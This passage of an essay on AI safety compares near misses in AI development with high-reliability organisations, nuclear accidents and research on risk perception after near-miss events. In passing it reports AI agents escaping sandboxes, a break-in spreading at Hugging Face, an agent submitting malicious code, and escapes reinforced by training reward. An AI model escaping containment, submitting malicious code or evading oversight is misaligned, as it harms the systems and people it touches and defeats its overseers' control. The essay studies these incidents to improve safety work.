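Other researchers have studied *high-reliability organisations*, which do dangerous work with very few disasters. Air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers are the usual examples. In a passage quoted by *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan says these researchers share the belief that well-designed and well-managed organisations can compensate for human weaknesses. Near misses are central to how the organisations do this. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes them as opportunities to find a weak point before it causes an accident.

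Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that these lessons carry over well to complex, high-risk systems, and argue for analysing the safety of the whole system. Aircraft carrier crews can learn from practice because they repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. An AI laboratory has much less chance to learn this way before the next model arrives.

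The disagreement depends largely on whether organisations learn from harmless failures. AI developers have a mixed record. Anthropic revised its first account of its incidents after further study, while OpenAI's staff let a test run continue after the June alert.

OpenAI's test also had both of Perrow's properties. The package server linked sandboxes that were supposed to be separate, and the break-in at Hugging Face spread within hours. But developers choose much of this coupling. They can remove shared servers. They can also use a monitor that pauses an agent before a risky action, which gives people time to respond that the operators of a failing reactor may not have.

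### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Researchers can rerun a software incident from the same moment, which they can't do with an accident involving a reactor or a bomber. They need not wait for 3,000 real escapes if replays and tests of the barriers can show how close each known escape came to disaster. Suppose they found that eight of ten harmless escapes each had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe and the other two each had a one in five chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe among the ten would then have been 37 percent, even though none happened.

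Replays cannot supply all of these numbers. Researchers can rerun a model to see what else it might have done, but they cannot rerun the decisions of the volunteer who rejected an agent's malicious code or the security team that noticed strange traffic. When an outcome depended on such people, estimates of how lucky it was will remain rough.

In another respect, AI is the harder case, because a model can learn from a near miss, whereas a reactor's physics stays the same. An escape that earns reward during training becomes more likely to happen again, and public accounts of an incident can influence later models that train on them. Developers can also train the behaviour away, but this changes the model, so the old model's safety record only partly applies to the new one.

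This makes near misses more valuable as clues to new kinds of failure than as entries in a count. Surfing Complexity's *You’re missing your near misses* (2025) argues that most serious incidents in large software systems are new, so fixing the causes of the last one does little to prevent the next, while a surprise that did no damage may give early warning of it. The post recommends treating near misses as seriously as real incidents, and its author would bet that no technology company puts the same effort into both.

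In AI safety, a *warning shot* is an incident that does limited harm but alarms developers and governments enough to make them act. The experiments give some reason to doubt that a harmless incident will have this effect, although behaviour outside the laboratory is less uniform. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents thought the risk was lower after the fire, yet were more willing to take nine precautions. Dillon also cites a study of South Carolina, where many people evacuated in 1996 for a hurricane that struck elsewhere. The false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about the next hurricane that year.

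Even when a near miss causes alarm, the alarm fades. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* combined a field study with two laboratory experiments and found that, over time, people lowered their estimates of the risk of similar attacks and of how close the failed attack had come to succeeding. Safety measures that depend on public concern therefore have the best chance of being adopted soon after an incident, when investigators may still know little about its causes.

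People can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. In 1979 an accident badly damaged the Three Mile Island nuclear power station but released very little radiation and killed nobody. Sandman recalls that the public took this as proof that nuclear power could go badly wrong, and the industry as proof of how safe it was.
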